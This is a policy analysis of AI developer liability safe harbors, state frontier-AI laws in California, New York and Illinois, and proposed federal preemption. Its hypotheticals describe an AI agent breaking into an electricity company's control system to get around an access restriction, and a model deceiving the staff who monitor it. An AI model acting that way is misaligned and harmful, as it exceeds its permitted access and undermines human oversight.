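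According to the Illinois General Assembly's page for *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on May 22, sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, a later version of SB 3261 that requires outside audits. SB 315 became law in July.

### The argument for protecting developers

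SB 3444 is a poor version of a safe harbor, and better ones have been proposed. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless or deceitful. The government would oversee the private bodies and could revoke the license of any that ignored violations. SB 813 was an attempt to put much of this into law.

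The usual arguments about expertise and uniformity support the proposal. A general-purpose model also has so many possible uses that its developer can't foresee every way a customer might abuse it. If developers had to pay damages for all abuse, they might withhold abilities that are useful to nearly everyone else. A specialist body could update its standards faster than courts or legislatures.

However, certifiers that depended on developers' fees would have the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had. The power to revoke a certifier's license helps only if officials notice the leniency before an accident and are willing to act.

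Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor who co-wrote *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, has raised the separate concern that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. If a developer runs a test and records worrying results, a plaintiff's lawyer may later show that record to a jury. A firm that expects to be sued may therefore prefer not to run such tests, or may tell its staff to avoid writing down what they find.

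This is the best argument for some legal protection, but SB 3444 does not solve the problem. Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk that one knows about. A developer that finds a danger and releases the model anyway might therefore be reckless and lose its immunity, while one that never looked is more likely to have been merely negligent and would keep it. The bill would so give developers another reason not to test beyond what their own protocols require.

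A legislature could limit the use of a firm's safety investigations as evidence against it without giving the firm immunity for accidents. A 2005 federal law keeps many reports that hospitals make to outside patient-safety organizations out of malpractice cases, but patients can still sue and use their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's candid analysis of its own tests and leave the raw results, the model's behavior and the developer's decisions available as evidence. The line between protected analysis and usable evidence would be hard to draw, because a test report is often the best proof of what the developer knew.

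### The argument from deterrence

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase AI developers' liability. He called OpenAI's approach in Illinois "pretty indefensible" and told Fortune that it would give developers almost complete protection from claims over the most extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. In his view, companies need the threat of liability as an incentive to worry about those risks.

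Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected to the standard of fault. She told Munis that the law usually holds companies that engage in highly dangerous activities liable regardless of their state of mind, and that proving a developer acted intentionally would be very hard. Recklessness would also defeat the immunity and is easier to prove than intent, but the injured person would still need to know a lot about what happened inside the company.

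Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt the developer. In his academic work, he proposes that courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident that exposed the same danger. Suppose a model's flaw causes $10 million of harm, and evidence shows that it had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm instead. The expected harm from that larger disaster was $500 million, so the developer would have to pay roughly that amount on top of the $10 million. The 1% would be hard to estimate, however. Experts disagree greatly about such probabilities, and a jury would have to choose among their estimates.

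The reply is also weak as a defense of SB 3444, because the immunity would begin at $1 billion. In May 2026, Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $900 billion valuation. A company that size could pay for a billion-dollar accident, so the threat of a lawsuit should still influence it. The device studies support this, since the larger manufacturers responded more to liability.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that requiring developers to carry insurance would be a decent step because insurers would then have to work out what the risks are. Weil warned that if the government covered the worst AI losses, as it does for nuclear power, without similar regulation, it would be giving up on policy to reduce those losses.

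### A careless developer that followed its protocol

A hypothetical developer spends $300 million on computing to train a model. It publishes a protocol that briefly covers all seven subjects, in which it promises one day of automated tests on short computer tasks and rules out external testers. The developer runs the tests, publishes the results and releases the model. Nobody at the company has considered how the model behaves when a customer leaves it working alone for a week, although competitors routinely test for this.

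A month later, a customer's AI agent running on the model is doing unsupervised maintenance. It hits an access restriction and, to get around it, breaks into an electricity company's control system and destroys $1.2 billion worth of equipment.

The electricity company would have a strong claim under ordinary negligence law, since courts give weight to a failure to follow the industry's safety practices. It would probably lose under SB 3444. The model is a frontier model, the damage exceeds $1 billion, and the agent acted alone in a way that would be criminal for a person. The developer did not know of the danger, so it was not reckless. It also published both documents and followed its protocol. The electricity company could still try to sue the customer, because the bill protects only developers, but the customer may be a small business that had no way to test the model.

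The immunity also removes much of the developer's financial reason to run the missing test. The firm in the earlier example spent only enough on care to meet a regulator's minimum, but here the developer sets the minimum itself.

A requirement to disclose everything the developer knows would not help the electricity company, because this developer had nothing to hide. It would help if an internal test had shown the model breaking into another system and the developer had left that out of its report. Under the bill as written, the developer could argue that a summary did not need to include the result, or that security justified a redaction. An explicit duty to disclose known dangers, like the one military contractors have under Boyle, would defeat those arguments, and the developer would lose its immunity. The electricity company would also need the right to prove the omission in court, which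 Michigan's drug patients in practice lacked. But a disclosure duty alone again favors the developer that never tested, so the law must also require a minimum amount of testing.

The effect of an outside audit depends on what the auditor must check. If the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its protocol, the developer passes and keeps its immunity, because it did follow the protocol. An auditor who also had to judge whether the protocol was adequate would probably notice that competitors ran longer tests. The developer would then have to run longer tests, which might prevent the accident, or release the model without immunity. This second kind of audit is more valuable but harder to carry out, because the auditor needs an accepted standard to compare the protocol with.

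Ending a developer's protection when new evidence appears would make no difference if the accident were the first sign of trouble. Suppose instead that two weeks after release, another customer had reported an agent breaking into a server without permission. SB 3444 would still protect the developer unless its response was reckless. A different statute could suspend protection from the day of such a report until the developer had investigated and either fixed the problem or warned its customers. The electricity company could then sue for negligence if the accident happened during that period. The drafters would have to define which reports count, because a popular model may generate thousands of complaints a day, and the developer would have no dependable protection if any of them could suspend it.

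Replacing immunity with a presumption of reasonable care would do the most to help the electricity company in the original version of the story. The company could point to tests run by the developer's competitors and ask the jury to find that a careful developer would have run them. The developer would keep some benefit, because meeting a demanding standard would give it good evidence to show the jury.

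The most defensible safe harbor would combine several of these. A developer would earn a presumption, not immunity, by passing an audit of whether its precautions were adequate. It would lose the presumption if it concealed a danger or ignored credible new evidence, and its candid safety analysis would be partly protected from use in court. This offers developers far less than SB 3444 did, and some would decide it wasn't worth the cost of the audit, so a legislature that wanted every developer audited would have to require it.

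### Bills that would make suing easier

By October 2026, several members of Congress were proposing the opposite of a safe harbor. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Easier third-party suits would matter to the electricity company in the example, which had no contract with either the developer or the customer. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

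The interest is bipartisan. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The earlier AI LEAD Act would establish federal liability for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary.

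The Trump administration now also relies on liability as an alternative to new regulation. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between the developer and the customer. A broad safe harbor would therefore weaken the main tool the administration says it prefers before courts had settled how it works.

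Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. President Trump could veto them. Immunity like that in SB 3444 looks unlikely to pass the new Congress on its own, but developers could still seek some protection in exchange for accepting mandatory tests or audits.

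## Deciding when federal engagement may replace stricter state rules

Developers that cannot get immunity from lawsuits can still ask for relief from a state's safety rules by arguing that they already work with the federal government. OpenAI asked California for such relief in August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models.

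*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified almost at once, because it had already committed to evaluations with CAISI and had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the code.

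This kind of rule, called substituted compliance, treats a firm as meeting one law's requirements because it meets another regime's. OpenAI's version was unusually loose because a developer would qualify by signing an agreement. Lehane did not propose what should happen if the developer later broke the agreement or left it.

### What each instrument requires

SB 53 became law that September. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The table compares the law, as set out in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), with the two substitutes OpenAI proposed.

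| Subject | SB 53 | CAISI agreement | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A safety framework covering ten subjects, and a report with each new model | No duty publicly described | Mostly information for regulators and customers |
| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty publicly described | To EU regulators |
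| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers | No duty publicly described | A commitment not to retaliate |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | None; the company can withdraw | None in the code, but fines under the EU's AI Act |

A CAISI agreement gives the government access to a model for testing, which SB 53 does not. But the agreement and the California law have almost nothing in common. If California had accepted a CAISI agreement in place of SB 53, it would have given up every duty in the first column in return for tests whose results it might never see.

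The EU code was the better of the two substitutes OpenAI proposed for state rules. It is voluntary, but developers sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Lehane was right that the code overlapped with much of what California was considering, but California could not have enforced it, and Californians would have had less published information.

OpenAI's proposal would also have exempted a developer that signed an agreement with CAISI from a less noticed part of SB 53. That provision forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. For example, a large developer could be fined for telling the public that a CAISI test had shown its model to be safe when it knew the test covered only cyberattacks. Under the proposal, a developer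 could have exaggerated what its CAISI agreement meant without violating this provision.

SB 53 is itself not very demanding. Developers write their own frameworks, no official approves them, and nobody outside the company has to check that it followed them. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the risk of a fine gives it a reason to promise little.

### Duplicated rules

Lehane mainly argued that California should avoid duplicating what other democratic governments already required. He added that national bodies can do testing that a state "simply cannot do", because such testing requires sensitive information and national security expertise. In a public summary the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of rules drawn from about 1,000 state bills could slow innovation without improving safety.

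In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds replied that OpenAI had confused harmonization with substitution. Governments harmonize their rules when they agree on definitions and cut repeated paperwork but each keep the power to enforce. Under substitution, a firm that complies with one regime no longer has to comply with the other. The post attributes to OpenAI several sentences that are not in its letter, but the distinction fits what Lehane did write.

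The critic conceded part of the point about expertise, agreeing that California should not run its own tests on classified biological threats. But the state doesn't need a security clearance to make a company publish its safety plan or report an accident, or to stop it from retaliating against a whistleblower. Lehane's argument is a good reason to have federal testing as well as state rules, but not to replace the rules with testing.

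The burden of duplication was also smaller than the 1,000 bills suggested. By July 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had laws of this kind, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they share a template that has effectively become a national standard. A developer can write one safety framework and publish it for all three states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had passed.

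Some differences remain. Suppose a developer discovers on March 1, 2027 that its model has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, by March 4, while California allows until March 16. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership statements and pay fees toward oversight. These differences are a nuisance, and a state could fix most of them by accepting a form filed with another government.

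### How the three states allow substitution

California's SB 53 gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. The law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be aimed at catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. SB 53's publication duties and whistleblower protections stay in force even if the office designates a federal standard.

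A developer that wants to use the alternative must tell the office. It then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. This lets the state accept nonbinding federal guidance. Ignoring the guidance wouldn't break federal law, but once a developer has chosen this route, California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't report.

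New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), they removed an annual outside audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the act's whistleblower section. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services decides which federal standards can replace the act's incident reporting rules. As in California, no other rules can be replaced this way, but a developer that uses a federal standard must send New York a copy of each federal report when it files it.

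That requirement fixes a weakness in California's version, under which the federal standard need not provide for any report to California. If a federal agency received a report and did nothing, California might not learn of the incident.

The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lets a developer satisfy the whole act by complying with a federal standard. The state's emergency management agency must designate any standard that qualifies, after consulting the attorney general.

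| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Who designates it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general |
| What it must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, handling of catastrophic risk, and outside audits |
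| Copies of federal reports to the state | Not required | Required | Not required |

The exemption needs an audit condition because it covers the whole act. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment. In Illinois the auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. If a federal standard without audits could replace the whole act, any developer could avoid the audit by choosing that standard. The condition prevents this, and Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the enacted law includes it.

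The conditions don't mention whistleblowers, however. A federal standard with good incident reporting and audits but no protection for employees might qualify, and a developer could then argue that it complied with the whole Illinois act, including the whistleblower section. The state could answer that the exemption applies only "to the extent that" the developer meets the federal standard, so Illinois law still covers any subject the standard leaves out. The state's reading is more sensible, but the legislature could have settled the question by listing whistleblower protection as a fifth condition.

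An injured person can still sue for negligence when a developer qualifies for a federal alternative, because the California and Illinois laws both preserve rights and remedies that exist under other law.

### Whether a CAISI agreement would qualify

A voluntary agreement with CAISI would not qualify as a substitute for state rules in California, Illinois or New York. California and Illinois accept only a federal law, regulation or guidance document, and a private agreement between an agency and one company is none of these. Davis Polk, a law firm, similarly describes New York's version as covering federal laws or guidance.

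The contents of CAISI's agreements would not qualify either. As NIST describes them, the agreements do not set a deadline for reporting harm caused by a released model. In Illinois, CAISI would also have to require an independent audit of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, which is different from testing the developer's model.

The contents of the framework for testing models under President Trump's June 2026 order are secret. While they remain secret, state officials cannot compare them with their state's own rules, so nobody could properly find the two equivalent.

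A voluntary CAISI guideline for reporting serious incidents within 15 days could qualify as a standard in California. If the state's Office of Emergency Services designated it, a developer could follow it in place of California's reporting rules. The guideline would not meet the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, a contract that prohibited a developer from disclosing a classified test result might excuse the developer from summarizing that result in public. The word "strictly" narrows the exception, and SB 53 already lets developers redact national security information. But a developer and a friendly agency could create the conflict themselves by writing a broad confidentiality clause. It would be safer to limit the exception to secrecy that federal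 law requires independently of the contract.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have accepted a federal testing agreement, and later endorsed SB 315, which does not accept such an agreement on its own. The company's position has changed considerably since its letter to Newsom.

### The federal bills

Under each of these state laws, the state decides whether a federal standard is good enough, and it can withdraw its approval. Congress, by contrast, can preempt a state rule without putting anything equivalent in its place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but later proposals have combined a narrower override of state law with federal duties.

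| Proposal | Main federal duties | State rules displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft released in June 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and audits by licensed outside bodies | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 | Transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, scaled to the developer's size | Intended to avoid a patchwork of state rules |
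| Senate draft, reported in September 2026 | A duty of care and possible government power to block a release | State AI laws, in terms not yet public |

The June draft, by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, borrows most of its rules from the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the federal and state rules and finds that the override would probably affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office described those laws as "federalized", but the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The bill would also preempt California's separate requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

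The draft's audit requirements are stronger than those in any of the three state laws. A large developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the developer had followed its own plan and whether its precautions were adequate. Auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, which removes one of their reasons to be thorough. The main safeguard would be CAISI's power to revoke a license.

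The draft is weaker on other points. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. It does not require an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers, as California and Illinois do. It also exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less, so a well-funded startup with few sales could train a very powerful model without having to report on it.

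The draft's definition of a reportable incident leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Under today's laws, the developer in the March 1 example would have to report to three states, but under the draft it might not have to report to anyone. But the draft does cover some dangerous events that have not yet hurt anybody, while state laws generally require a report only after actual harm.

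Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn "the current floor" on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". This is the most serious drawback of preemption, even if the federal duties are good when they pass. Illinois modeled its law on one that California had passed less than a year earlier, and added audits. The draft would prevent states from making that kind of improvement for three years. The time limit reduces the harm, as do the exemptions for general state laws, rules on how people use AI, and common law remedies, which would still allow the hospital in the earlier example to sue over the cyberattack.

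The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted a similar bill that displaced fewer state laws and gave federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

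The Senate negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were considering a tougher proposal. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, notes that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had published no text. A federal power to stop a release would be a much better reason to set aside state rules than voluntary testing is. But the strength of a duty of care depends on who can enforce it, and until there is a text, nobody can tell whether injured people or state attorneys general could do so.

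Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The Democratic majorities that take over in January could still approve an override of state law, since Trahan and Klobuchar, both Democrats, have worked on proposals that include one.

### The White House Accord

The September 2026 accord between President Trump and six AI companies is a useful test because it looks more like regulation than a testing agreement does, and its audit provisions overlap with Illinois's requirements. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

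The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards those auditors may need to apply are due. An auditor hired in December could check whether a company keeps its promises, but not yet whether it meets the accord's minimum.

A company that misses either deadline breaks no law and faces no fine. It might suffer bad publicity or annoy an administration that has already used export controls against one developer. Those are real incentives, but they depend on officials noticing and caring. If a company falsely told the public that it had hired an independent auditor to examine catastrophic risks, the clearest penalty might come from California, under SB 53's rule on misleading statements. A state that gave up its own law because of the accord would remove one of the few ways to enforce the commitments in the accord.

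The accord would not qualify as a substitute in any of the three states as it stood in early December. It is not a law or regulation, and its announced terms set no deadline for reporting incidents. The January standards might count as a guidance document if the government publishes them. To qualify in California or New York, they would also need equivalent rules on incident reporting. To qualify in Illinois, they would need equivalent rules on incident reporting, audits and catastrophic risk.

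By early December, there was no clear public example of a company or official citing the accord as a reason to reject a binding law, but the accord was barely two months old, and lobbyists can make that argument in private. OpenAI made the same kind of argument about other voluntary engagement in its letter to Newsom, as did the James Madison Institute when it opposed a new checkpoint for AI. It is reasonable to expect someone to make it about the accord once the auditors are in place, but this is only a prediction.

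### A test for equivalence

A legislator who hears that federal engagement makes a state rule unnecessary can ask four things:

1. **Equal duties.** Does the federal arrangement require the same companies to do at least as much, for each state duty that would be lost?
2. **Public evidence.** Can people outside the company and the agency see what the company did?
3. **Enforcement.** Can somebody detect a breach and punish it?
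4. **Loss of the exemption.** Do the state's rules apply again if the company leaves, breaks its promises, or the government stops doing its part?

| | CAISI agreement | White House Accord | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal duties | No | No | Stronger on audits, weaker on some incidents and whistleblowing |
| Public evidence | Little | Unclear before the standards appear | Published frameworks and model reports; audit reports go to CAISI and to states that ask |
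| Enforcement | None | No penalties | Fines of up to $1 million a day, and court orders sought by federal or state attorneys general |
| Loss of the exemption | OpenAI's 2025 request did not provide for it | No terms for it | The override ends after three years, however well or badly federal enforcement goes |

The first condition works best when applied to one duty at a time. A strong federal audit can justify dropping a state audit, but not dropping protection for whistleblowers, who may know things the auditor was never shown. California's exemption, which covers only incident reporting, is easier to judge than Illinois's exemption from a whole act, and adding New York's copies would make it safer.

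Confidential testing can meet the second condition if the agency publishes a short summary of each test's scope and unresolved problems. A state does not need the details of a cyberattack that a model was able to carry out.

The fourth condition is the easiest to neglect. SB 53 handles the simplest case by ending a developer's exemption when the developer tells the state it no longer intends to follow the federal standard. California must also withdraw a designation if the federal standard stops meeting its conditions. But those conditions concern the standard's content, and a federal agency can stop enforcing a rule without changing its text.

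In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, while its agreements with developers stayed in place. A state that had exempted developers because CAISI was testing their models and publishing the results would have lost the published results while the developers kept their exemption. A better statute would make the exemption expire every year unless a state official confirmed that the federal agency had received reports, acted on them and told the public what it could.
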